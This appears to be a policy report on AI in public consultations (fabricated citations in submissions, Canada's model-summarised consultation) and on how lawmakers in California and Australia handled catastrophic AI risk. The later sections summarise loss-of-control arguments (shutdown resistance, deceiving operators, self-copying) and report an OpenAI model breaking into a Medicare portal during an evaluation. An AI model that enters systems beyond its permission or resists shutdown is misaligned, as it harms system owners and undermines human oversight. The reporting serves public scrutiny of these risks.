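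More seriously, some committee reports had already cited submissions in which most of the sources appeared to be invented, according to AInauten's *‘Scary’: how misinformation and AI hallucinations are infiltrating Australia’s parliament*, a summary of the analysis. A false reference does little damage in a submission nobody reads, but once a committee repeats the claim in its own report, later readers will cite the committee, much as campaigners cited the Council of Europe's text on electromagnetic sensitivity. An Australian professor of regulation warned that members of parliament could base decisions on evidence that does not exist.

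The two faults the newspaper counted need different checks. Anyone can detect an invented paper by checking the journal that supposedly published it. To detect that a submission misdescribes a real paper, somebody has to read the paper or ask its author, as the reporters did with Oreskes. People misdescribed research long before chatbots, so some of the 39 may contain ordinary human errors or spin.

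### A federal bill that checks for humans

In June 2026, Clay Higgins, a Republican member of the US House of Representatives, introduced a bill on comments to federal agencies. The amended text that replaced it, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being had submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments, meaning large organised batches of identical or "substantively identical" texts, and publish a policy on how they handle mass and computer-generated comments. The government's auditors would report within two years on how to identify machine-written comments and how common they are.

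Higgins explained that, before AI was involved, his staff had found identical comments from false profiles, with one person behind many emails. His bill would not stop that person, because it tests whether a human submitted the comment. A human who submits 20,000 comments under other people's names would pass. Washington State's sign-in page already has a box for confirming that the user is not a bot, and it did not protect Senator Hunt.

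The bill is more useful for handling copies. The label applies to texts with the same substance, so it could cover letters that a language model had reworded for each signatory. The original version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), would also have let an agency post one sample of a mass comment with a count of the rest, but the amended text drops this. Posting every copy is tedious for readers, but it lets people discover forgeries by searching for their own names, and it preserves any paragraph that a sender added. Neither version would change the weight an agency gives to mass comments.

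Higgins told colleagues that he had changed the bill to meet the minority's concerns and that no one should oppose it. The House Oversight Committee approved it in July, with 24 Republicans in favour and 19 Democrats against, according to Legis1.

### California's law on AI and public participation

California's Senate Bill 1159 passed its final votes in August 2026 by 74 to 0 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor signed it on 30 September, and it probably takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), an AI system is not a "person" under the state's laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking and environmental review. The law also bans knowingly using AI to make it falsely appear that a real person took part in a government proceeding.

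As first written, the bill did not distinguish real people who use AI from invented people. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed the distinction in June, in its analysis *SB 1159* (2026). The committee noted that no agency was treating AI systems as people, so the effect of the original wording was unclear. AI can, for example, help somebody with a disability draft a comment or prepare testimony. The final law therefore protects people who use AI for their own participation, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

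That condition will be hard to apply. The First Amendment Coalition, which defends press freedom, was concerned for reporters who use AI to send the same records request to many agencies. It and Oakland Privacy also feared that officials could declare a real person to be an AI and ignore them, or would have to question people to find out whether they were real. People may comment under an alias at local meetings in California, which rules out a strict identity check there.

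The new ban on false representation covers forged participation only when somebody uses AI to do it. The campaign for the ban began with the Southern California emails, which the bill's author, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, cited as 20,000 comments generated by AI. If Clevinger's denial is true, the ban would not have applied to them. A consultant who pastes names onto a letter by hand could be prosecuted only under older laws on fraud or identity theft. The section also sets no penalty of its own.

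Associations of California's cities and counties also overstated the evidence for the bill. They wrote that "many" people in the air agency's check had been unaware of their messages, when the number was three. Legislators, who were trying to protect public records from unreliable claims, could have corrected this one with a call to the agency.

The law lets agencies check for AI use with the verification tools that AI developers must provide under an earlier California statute. Those tools examine images, audio and video, so they could help detect a faked witness on a video call. They do not cover written text, the form that nearly all public comments take.

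### Checks that fit the fault

The table compares how the two measures, and two simple checks by staff, would deal with the kinds of submission in these cases.

| What arrives | Federal bill | California law | Asking the named sender | Looking up references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real person's views, drafted with AI, with sound sources | Accepts it, subject to each agency's policy | Protects it at ordinary volume | Confirms it | Finds nothing wrong |
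| A real person's submission with invented sources | Accepts it, subject to each agency's policy | Protects it at ordinary volume | Confirms it | Finds the fault |
| A forged name on a letter that a human wrote | Misses the forgery, but labels the letter if it belongs to a mass campaign | Does not cover it | Finds the fault if the person replies | Does not help |
| A forged name on a letter that AI wrote | The same | Forbids it | Finds the fault if the person replies | Does not help |

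Asking senders to confirm their comments works best at the moment of submission. The Southern California agency is considering a secure portal for comments. The portal could email each commenter a link and accept the comment only after somebody clicks it, which would stop a campaign from using a resident's real email address without their knowledge. A forger could still create new addresses, so an agency that receives an unusual number of comments should also phone a random sample of the people named. Neither step requires an identity card. Publishing the result with the total, for instance that 80 of 100 people reached had confirmed their comments, would give a board more information than the total alone.

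None of these checks would reveal who paid for a campaign, because residents can sincerely agree to send letters that a company has paid somebody to collect. In the Bay Area, people learned about Chevron's money through reporting, and in Southern California the funder is still unknown. A rule requiring advocacy platforms to name their client on every message would address this problem, and it would apply equally to a gas company and an environmental group.

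Some people propose that submitters should declare any use of AI. California has had a related law since 2019, but according to the Assembly analysis, it covers bots that deceive people to sell something or influence an election, which leaves out comments to a regulator. A declaration would have flagged the Rainforest Reserves submissions if the writer had been as frank in it as he or she was with the newspaper. But it would also flag a careful submission by somebody who used AI because they write poor English, and it becomes less informative as more people use AI. Richard Pye, the clerk of the Australian Senate, warned against dismissing AI-assisted submissions out of hand, because the tools help people who could not otherwise put their case to Parliament. He had hoped that a trial of Microsoft's Copilot might produce a way of flagging machine-written text. Even a perfect detector would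 not show whether a submission's claims are true, and the withdrawn submission, which mixed AI text with sound human text, was a problem because of its false allegations.

Checking references is more promising and needs no judgement about who wrote the text. A committee can require a link or catalogue number for each study that a submission relies on. Software can look these up, so staff only have to examine the ones that fail. They can then give submitters a few days to make corrections before publication, which lets honest people who trusted a chatbot fix the mistake. Governments already use AI for the much harder job of summarising public comments, as Canada did in its consultation on artificial intelligence.

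Staff cannot read every paper to check whether a submitter has described it fairly, but they don't need to, because only a small share of references reaches a committee's report. Before a committee repeats a claim from a submission, someone should open the original study and cite that instead. This would have kept the invented sources out of the Australian reports. When a submission makes allegations against a named company or person, staff should send the passage to the accused and give them time to reply before publishing it, as a newspaper normally would.

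## Canada's consultation on artificial intelligence, summarised by AI

In October 2025 the Canadian government asked the public what its next national strategy on artificial intelligence should contain. It received more than 64,000 answers and used four language models to sort and summarise them. The consultation was run by the industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), not by Parliament. Parliament had been considering a comprehensive law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but the bill died when the session ended in January 2025 (Baker McKenzie, 2026). After the April election the prime minister, Mark Carney, appointed Evan Solomon as the country's first AI minister, and Solomon announced the consultation on 26 September. MPs later questioned him about it, and they would have to pass any resulting law.

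### Thirty days and 26 questions

The online form was open from 1 to 31 October and had 26 questions under eight headings, including research, commercialisation, public trust and security. According to ISED's *Mobilisation au sujet de la prochaine stratégie du Canada en matière d'IA* (2026), the French edition of the official summary, more than 11,300 people gave more than 64,600 answers, the largest response in ISED's history. That averages fewer than six answers per person, so each heading probably drew a quite different group of respondents.

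About 83% replied as individuals and 17% for an organisation. Only 1,860 people, about one respondent in six, named the sector they worked in, and 35% of them were in computing and related fields. ISED's web page, *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, lists "IT/technology/cybersecurity (35%)" among the groups it heard from, but doesn't mention that the percentage excludes everyone who named no sector. Of the 3,132 who gave a location, 7.6% were in Quebec, where more than a fifth of Canadians live.

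Most of the questions presupposed that the goal was wider use of AI. One asked what help "would make our champions own the podium". Others asked about risks, standards and regulation, but none asked whether Canada should adopt the technology more slowly or keep it out of some areas.

Solomon also appointed a task force of 28 people from universities, companies, think tanks and other organisations, who wrote 32 reports. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the law professor Teresa Scassa writes that the task force had no Black member until Black scholars protested and the government added a law student. CUPE (2025), a public employees' union, had a staff member on the task force but still complained to Solomon about the short timetable.

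### What the models did and what ISED disclosed

ISED first ran the answers through SimpleSurvey, a Canadian survey tool that identifies keywords, topics and positive or negative sentiment. It then used its own automated "classification pipeline" to clean the answers and sort them into themes and subthemes. The pipeline ran on four language models: Claude Haiku from Anthropic, Command A from the Canadian company Cohere, Gemini Flash from Google and GPT-5 nano from OpenAI. Staff reviewed the work at several stages and reported "at least a 90% success rate" in sorting answers by specific intent, according to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). The pipeline also wrote plain-language summaries, and staff paraphrased or copied parts of them into the published text.

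This was more than governments usually disclose. Scassa thought it would be astonishing if other departments had not already used such tools without telling anyone. But the disclosure was not detailed enough for a reader to repeat the analysis. In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, listed many of the missing details.

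| Step | What ISED disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | The survey tool and the four models | The prompts, and why it needed four models |
| Checking | Human review and the 90% figure | How many answers staff checked and what counted as success |
| Weighting | Nothing | How many people raised each point, and whether an organisation counted for more than an individual |
| Writing | That some text came directly from the models | Which passages |

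ISED used the same pipeline on the task force's reports. One task force member was Cohere's chief AI officer, and another, an investor in Cohere, urged the government to back the company as a national champion. Cohere's model therefore helped summarise advice from people with a stake in Cohere. Nothing suggests that this changed the summary, but ISED could easily have left that model out for these reports.

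Attard-Frost also raised privacy concerns. ISED removed names from the published answers but kept job descriptions and personal stories that might identify someone. Respondents had no way to keep their answers out of the models, and ISED did not say whether any of their data had left the country.

### How a sound concern can disappear

A 90% success rate is good enough for measuring common themes, but it can hide rare ones. Suppose 50 answers raise the same unusual concern, and the pipeline spreads its errors evenly among 100 themes. It would misfile about 6,460 answers, or roughly 65 per theme, so the theme for the unusual concern would hold 45 answers that belong there and 65 that do not. A reviewer would see mostly errors there and might well fold the theme into a larger one. The number of themes is invented, but any sorter with a fixed error rate has this problem when a category is small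 enough.

Spot checks would seldom reveal the loss. If ten of the 64,600 answers contained a particular warning, a random check of 1,000 answers would have about a one in seven chance of including any of them. Even then, a reviewer who confirmed only that the answer was under a sensible theme would not know whether the final text mentioned the warning.

Sorting by subject can also merge opposed views, because it groups everyone who writes about regulation, and a model's summary of that group will favour what its members share. The task force's reports show how this can happen. Daniel Debow, of the business group Build Canada, wanted rules to be "clear and lightweight" and opposed reviving the lapsed bill. Mary Wells, an engineering dean, wanted an independent regulator and "red lines" that no system may cross. In the official summary, ISED reported broad support for ethical safeguards and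 streamlined regulation together. Both experts could find a phrase they liked in that sentence, but it would not help a minister choose between their proposals. Sentiment labels don't necessarily help, because an answer hostile to AI and one hostile to regulating it may both count as negative.

Scassa told the Canadian Press that AI is well suited to finding themes and detecting letter-writing campaigns. She was more worried that a system might treat polished industry submissions differently from passionate ones by people afraid for their jobs (Karadeglija, 2025, *Ottawa using AI to review public comments on its national AI strategy*).

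ISED was aware of the risk that rare views would be lost. Outside researchers suggested using the task force's reports to refine the search for "meaningful minority opinions" among the public's answers. This would help find technical points that an expert had also made, but it would help less with concerns that no expert on the task force shared. Critics were complaining that the task force had no members from human rights or civil liberties groups.

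ISED also received nearly 300 papers and letters that did not follow the 26 questions. It summarised those from businesses, government bodies and non-governmental organisations, but not those from individuals and academics. This was the clearest omission, and it was probably a human decision rather than a model's. An academic with evidence of a risk that the questions did not cover had good reason to send a paper, but the summary would have left it out.

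### Two outside checks

ISED published the public's answers and the task force's reports along with its summary, so others could check it immediately. According to *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, staff at the technology news site BetaKit listed terms for each theme and used a short program to search for them. Terms for economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and terms for harms in 34.6%. The article also gives figures of 32% for ethical harms alone, 27% for environmental harms and 21% for productivity. ISED had written that people were divided between optimism and scepticism, without giving numbers for either. When BetaKit asked how the government had weighted the answers, the minister's office pointed to the published summary and data.

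The near tie usefully corrects a text without numbers, but it does not show how many people were for or against anything. A complaint that privacy rules are strangling small firms counts as a mention of "privacy", and so does a parent's worry about it. The form's questions also prompted some of the vocabulary. "Ethics" and related words were the most common group, and one question asked how to keep research "ethically grounded". "Environment" was also in the top ten, but another question asked about the "business enabling environment", so some of those mentions may not have been about nature. Two people reading a random sample of 400 answers to one question could have estimated the split among those who answered it to within about five percentage points. The sample would not find rare warnings, and only a representative survey could show what Canadians in general think, but ministers would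 have learned more from it than from either the summary or the word count.

In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, tested ISED's summary of the 32 expert reports by giving the reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asking for the main themes and disagreements. He found that ISED had consistently softened what the experts wrote. Many had argued that Canada was good at research but bad at turning it into products, that slow government was part of the cause, and that public purchasing would help firms more than grants would. ISED listed these as parallel priorities. Geist thought the largest gap was on trust and safety, where some experts wanted rules quickly and others feared that broad rules would slow adoption and hurt domestic firms.

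Geist used the same kind of tool he was criticising, and because he asked for disagreements, he was bound to get some. But other readers support him. A human reporter at BetaKit read all 348 pages, and the outlet's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* describes a common diagnosis followed by sometimes conflicting proposals. Jaxson Khan, a former policy adviser to ISED, reached the same view after reading some of the reports, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* (2026).

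None of this proves that the models did the softening. Officials have always written bland summaries of arguments they would rather not settle in public, and Scassa noted that people spin results without AI. She worried that a technical account of the method can make ordinary spin look objective. She noticed that calls for meaningful regulation appeared throughout the body of the summary, but the conclusion stressed clarity, certification and audits. She overstated this a little, since the conclusion in the French edition also lists strict liability laws, but the emphasis did shift.

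### The boycott and the People's Consultation

Some critics' views never entered the data. In October 2025, more than 160 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International's Canadian sections and many academics, signed an open letter to the ministers. They asked ISED to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, make the task force more representative and rewrite the survey without "leading language". They would not take part until then, according to the copy of the letter published by BCCLA, a civil liberties association in British Columbia, as *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy*.

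The boycott's organisers accepted that some of the people best able to document harms to privacy, workers and minorities would be absent from the consultation. Their evidence was therefore missing from the 11,300 submissions, the AI analysis and any later count. ISED did not mention the controversy in its summary.

The signatories instead ran their own People's Consultation on AI. It opened on 21 January 2026 and let people write a basic or expert submission or hold a small local meeting, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI launched as antidote to Canada's 30-day rapid sprint* (2026). It closed two months later with 65 submissions. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association asked for mandatory equity and human rights assessments of public-sector AI, and others wrote about lost jobs or AI in schools, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65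 submissions to feds* (2026).

Like ISED's participants, these participants were self-selected, and their 65 submissions are not evidence of wide support. But one official could read them all in a few days without an AI pipeline. On 30 March, Cynthia Khoo sent them to the prime minister, several ministers and the clerks of five parliamentary committees, and asked for an acknowledgement (Khoo 2026, *Submissions from the People's Consultation on AI*).

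### The minister's defence

Solomon answered questions about the consultation on 5 February 2026, according to the House of Commons ethics committee's *Evidence* (2026). His exchange with Luc Thériault, a Bloc Québécois MP, is in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #26 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. Solomon argued that AI had let officials do in eight days what would otherwise have taken eight months or more, that the summaries "were not determinative", and that anyone could read the original answers. He said he and his staff had read the task force's reports. Thériault asked how he could be sure that anonymous answers came from real people, given how easily AI can write them. Solomon did not answer directly, and Thériault offered no evidence that AI had written any of them. Asked how many of the letter's signatories he had met, Solomon replied that he did not know who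 they were, although the letter was addressed to him and listed them.

Another Bloc MP, Maxime Blanchette-Joncas, had moved that the ministry hand over the names of everyone who made a submission. The science committee postponed the motion, according to Global News' *AI strategy must prioritize trust as Canadians voice skepticism* (2026). Confirming each respondent's email address would have addressed the same doubt without exposing private citizens.

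Saving time is a strong argument for using the models but a weak one for the 30-day limit. ISED published its summary on 2 February, the date to which critics had wanted the deadline extended, and the strategy came out on 4 June. If ISED had granted the extension and then spent eight days analysing the answers, it would still have had the results almost four months before the strategy came out.

### What reached the strategy

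In the foreword to ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* ("AI for All", 2026), Solomon wrote that the strategy "reflects their voices, their concerns, and their ambitions", referring to the participants. Some of the strategy matches what respondents asked for. The government promised a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products, C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to evaluate models, and new laws on deepfakes, children's safety online and surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set each customer's price.

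Other requests fared less well. Non-governmental organisations wanted comprehensive regulation, but companies should expect laws on selected issues, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada Federal Government Releases Refreshed National AI Strategy* (2026). The firm's account mentions neither an independent regulator nor the strict liability laws that respondents had called for. Many respondents had warned against deploying AI too early and were deeply sceptical of generative AI. The government nonetheless set a target of raising business adoption from 12% to 60% by 2034 and promised every post-secondary student access to "trusted AI agents", according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026).

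ISED used other figures to describe public opinion, reporting that 34% of Canadians think AI is good for society, 36% think it is harmful, and half regard it as a threat to humanity. It then treated low trust and low literacy as the "binding constraints" on adoption, to be overcome with training and safeguards. That is a legitimate policy, but it turns the respondents' doubts about whether to adopt AI into a problem of how to persuade them.

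It is impossible to tell how much the consultation influenced the strategy. Solomon and Carney had argued for many of the strategy's ideas before the consultation began, and ISED did not publish a list of the proposals it rejected with its reasons. Unlike the US communications regulator after its inquiry into radiation limits, ISED did not have to show a court that it had responded to comments. Critics, including the Conservative opposition, called the strategy "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026).

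The critics may get another hearing in Parliament. Bill C-36, a privacy bill, has had its first reading in the House of Commons, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada*. If the bill goes to a committee, the members can call for submissions, and several committees already have the 65 submissions that Khoo sent.

### The American request for comments

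The White House science office ran a similar consultation earlier in 2025. In February it asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan and gave people until 15 March. It received about 10,000 replies, published them in April, and released the plan in July. Because it was not proposing a rule, it had no duty to answer significant comments.

The science office's notice asked respondents to include a statement allowing the government to reuse their text in the plan "without attribution". A reader who wants to know whether a company wrote part of the plan therefore has to search the replies for matching words. The replies were public, but the office apparently published no summary that outsiders could test, as Geist and BetaKit tested ISED's in Canada.

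## Catastrophic AI risk before lawmakers in Australia and California

Half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, according to Canadian government figures. Ministers in Ottawa treated that fear mainly as an obstacle to adoption, but lawmakers in California and Australia have had to consider whether it is justified. This is harder than judging a claim about phone masts, because the relevant specialists disagree and there is no past disaster of this kind to study.

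### The claim and its critics

People who warn of catastrophe from AI usually have one of two harms in mind. In misuse, somebody uses a model to do something they could not do alone, such as making a biological weapon or shutting down a power grid. In loss of control, the system does things that its developers do not want and cannot stop. Those who warn of loss of control argue that developers train a model by rewarding measurable results, but cannot fully inspect what it has learned to pursue. They add that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist a shutdown, because a shutdown would keep it from reaching that goal. Its operators may discover the problem too late if it can also deceive them or copy itself to other computers.

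In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. Later that year the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those contacted. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5%.

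Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the fear is far-fetched because current methods are a long way from producing such a system. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who study the harms of existing systems, object that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI already hurts, and that it makes the companies' products sound more powerful than they are.

This division among specialists makes the claim credible, though not necessarily likely. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources explains in *International AI safety report 2026* that an international panel of independent experts reviewed the evidence for policymakers without recommending policies. In February 2026 the panel judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working on their own for long periods.

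The public's worry is broader. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) cites an August survey by JWS Research in which 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk, 17% saw it as an opportunity and 28% were conflicted. These figures show unease about AI, but they do not separate fear of catastrophe from fear of unemployment or faked images, so they do not establish that 44% expect a disaster.

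### California's first bill

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, caused for instance by a weapon or by a model acting with little human oversight. They would also have had to hire outside auditors, report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down.

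Before each hearing in California, committee staff write an analysis that explains the bill, quotes letters for and against it, and lists the organisations on each side. Staff sort the letters by position, not by accuracy, and the list doesn't give an organisation's membership size, funding or expertise. The sponsors of SB 1047 included the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, and its opponents included the state chamber of commerce and technology trade associations. Legislators who wanted to know what either side stood to gain had to find out for themselves.

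Much of the public argument was about credibility. Critics pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems and might win business from compulsory audits. He gave up his stake that summer. Wiener accused the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator of falsely claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee a harm. The claim probably grew out of a provision that made it perjury to lie to the state in safety documents. Wiener removed that provision in August.

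Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should set the rules. Two former OpenAI researchers replied that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop its systems safely. Anthropic, after winning several amendments, said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked the governor to sign it.

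Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, opposed the bill, which she thought gave too much weight to hypothetical threats and too little to misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, also opposed it and warned that it would hurt academic research and developers who publish their models for anyone to use.

The governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Earlier that month he had said that he had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones, but in his veto message he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected to the threshold, writing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models might give the public "a false sense of security" because small, specialised models could prove as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored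 whether a system was used in a risky setting. These were fair criticisms of the drafting, but they were better reasons to widen the bill than to have no law.

### The expert report and the second bill

Newsom asked Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to lead a group advising the state. Li had publicly opposed the bill, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up. By the standard that New Hampshire's radiation commission failed to meet, perhaps she should have testified instead of writing the findings. But her history makes the findings more persuasive on one point, because the group did not dismiss the concern about catastrophic risk.

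The group published a draft in March 2025, took comments and finished the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June. Its members argued that evidence for policy should include modelling, experiments and the history of other industries as well as harms that have already occurred. They pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. They cited tobacco and fossil fuels as industries whose own researchers knew about harms that the public did not. They also wrote that evidence on AI's contribution to weapons risks and loss of control had grown since their March draft. They recommended that companies disclose more about safety, that outsiders be able to test models, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports.

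Wiener rewrote his second bill, SB 53, along these lines. Anthropic supported it, but technology trade associations still opposed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident |
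| Duty before release | Take reasonable care; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

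Legislators kept the definition of the danger almost intact but dropped most of the duties to prevent it. The law covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, commit serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade their developer's control. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk and follow what they publish, but the state does not decide whether the plan is good enough. Legislators thus treated the concern as serious enough to monitor without settling how likely it is.

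SB 53 also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel through which companies and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. Staff there will have to sort credible reports from noncredible ones, as legislative committees do with public input. The law's definition of an incident will help them, but they will be at a disadvantage because outsiders can seldom see inside the companies where most incidents would occur.

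### Australia's joint committee

An Australian Senate committee had considered the same concern in 2024. In Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, its members quoted the Law Council on both foreseeable risks and those that may emerge only later. According to Muscat's *Parliamentary inquiry finds AI could threaten public safety* (2024), they reported that AI could cause "catastrophic harm" because people do not fully understand its capabilities, and called for economy-wide laws on high-risk uses. The Australian Government (2026) did not reply until 1 April 2026, when it likened AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Hunter Jay, a software engineer who directs the Sydney AI Safety Space, objected in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report* (2026) that the government was ignoring physical dangers. The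 comparison omits what worries people like Jay, which is that AI, unlike electricity, can choose actions.

On 20 August 2026 both houses of the Australian Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which the opposition had proposed. Opposition spokesmen Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) said in their *Joint Statement* that AI posed "moral, strategic and economic challenges". The committee's remit covered security, productivity, living standards, data sovereignty, copyright and the adequacy of existing laws. Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) counted 13 areas of focus in *From patchwork to playbook* and reported that submissions would close on 14 September, with the final report due by 30 November.

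GetUp's *Stop the Stitch Up* (2026), a petition on a campaign group's site, called this a sham. The petitioner counted 16 working days to respond to 14 terms of reference, and suspected that the two major parties had already decided the findings. The petition, addressed to Kate Chaney, an independent member of the committee, asked for more time. It was not an official parliamentary petition, so nobody was obliged to answer it, however many people signed.

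People who met the 14 September deadline wrote about rogue AI without knowing that an AI agent had already broken into a government system. On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model, searching for answers during an evaluation, had entered a web portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and seen unpublished statistics. Pearlman recounts that OpenAI learned of this in August and emailed a public government address on 10 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public about two weeks later.

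Companies, creators and business groups supplied the submissions that drew most press attention. Anthropic wrote that the industry "needs to slow the pace at which AI capabilities improve", according to The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026). It also wanted Australia to adopt the most advanced models faster for defence and to create copyright exemptions so that Anthropic could train models there. Google argued that existing laws already covered AI. The national broadcaster, the ABC, rejected the companies' claim that licensing so much training material was unworkable. Anthropic's warning may have been sincere, but it came with commercial requests, so members had reason to check it against sources that were not also asking for something.

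### A hearing or a sales pitch

At its first hearing, in Sydney on 6 October, the committee heard from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the ABC. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear and sent Kwon, who apologised. Near the end, Andrew Hastie, one of the MPs who had proposed the committee, gave Kwon 60 seconds for an "elevator pitch" on the benefits of AI to parents and workers.

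Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, wrote in The Guardian the next day that the members should have asked harder questions. When he appeared before the committee on 21 October, its deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he had not sent them any questions (Brookes 2026, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*). Duniam's complaint put the burden on the wrong person, because members choose the witnesses and their order. They could have heard from independent researchers before the companies, or asked those researchers for questions in advance.

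The hearing still had value beyond publicity. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Both Kwon and Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said they would welcome a duty to report incidents, although Kwon had earlier opposed SB 1047, which contained such a duty.

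Darcie Newland of the Working with Women Alliance objected in The Point, an outlet run by the Australia Institute think tank, that members had given the companies "free rein to advertise". She was more concerned that talk of machines escaping control was drawing attention away from abuse that already occurs. Men use AI to make sexual images of women they know, and offenders produce synthetic images of child abuse. She wrote that the committee had not asked about these harms.

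A committee can investigate her examples without a forecast, using ordinary evidence from police, schools and victims. But fear of catastrophe probably did not crowd them out. According to press accounts, members spent much of their time on copyright, investment and a breach that had already happened. The inquiry also had room for a pitch to parents, but with 13 subjects and three months to finish, it was bound to neglect something.

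### The letter and the final report

On the night of 12 October the committee sent Albanese six pages of early advice. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings, and wanted companies to give the security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training models in Australia. It also asked for a review of copyright settings and a permanent parliamentary inquiry into AI.

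David Pocock, an independent senator, then alleged that the prime minister's office had vetted the letter. A reporter for the news agency AAP saw a copy on which a senior adviser had suggested changes and written "fine" beside some passages, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). Duniam and the committee's chair, Labor MP Jo Briskey, insisted that the committee worked independently. The marked copy is good evidence that the government saw the committee's advice before officially receiving it. It does not show that anyone altered a recommendation, and Pocock complained that the chair had no time to consider the adviser's changes. Publishing the draft and the adviser's comments would have let people check whether any recommendations had changed.

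The final report followed in late November with more than 40 recommendations, including a new standing committee, payment for creators whose work trains AI models and an AI Safety Regulator. Albanese had already flagged the regulator on 10 November, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. As in the 5G inquiry, ministers had announced their answer before the committee finished. The committee also backed data centres and the training of advanced models in Australia, subject to conditions, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

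Pocock wrote a 69-page dissent. According to CPA's *Pocock* (2026), an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, he said the major parties were "not taking the risks of AI seriously" and relied on vague promises of benefits. His proposals include a 5% levy on data centres' revenue and a pause in approving new ones. The risks listed in the article are mostly to jobs, housing, water and power prices, which suggests that mass harm was not a central concern even for the committee's strongest critic.

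The government had meanwhile accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review of AI and cyber risks. Officials are to consider a deadline for reporting incidents, but the review creates no duty to report them, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). So in November, the two companies that testified about their agents' conduct had accepted a rule that the government had not yet written.

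### What a committee can check

A committee can begin by breaking the claimed mechanism into steps and asking which of them people have observed. One step in the argument about loss of control is that a model will do things its developers did not intend in order to complete a task, and the Medicare breach is evidence for that step. It is not evidence that developers would be unable to stop such a model, and Kwon described the intrusion as accidental and "not super sophisticated". For misuse, the committee would ask whether a model helps a novice get past the hard parts of making a weapon, which researchers can test.

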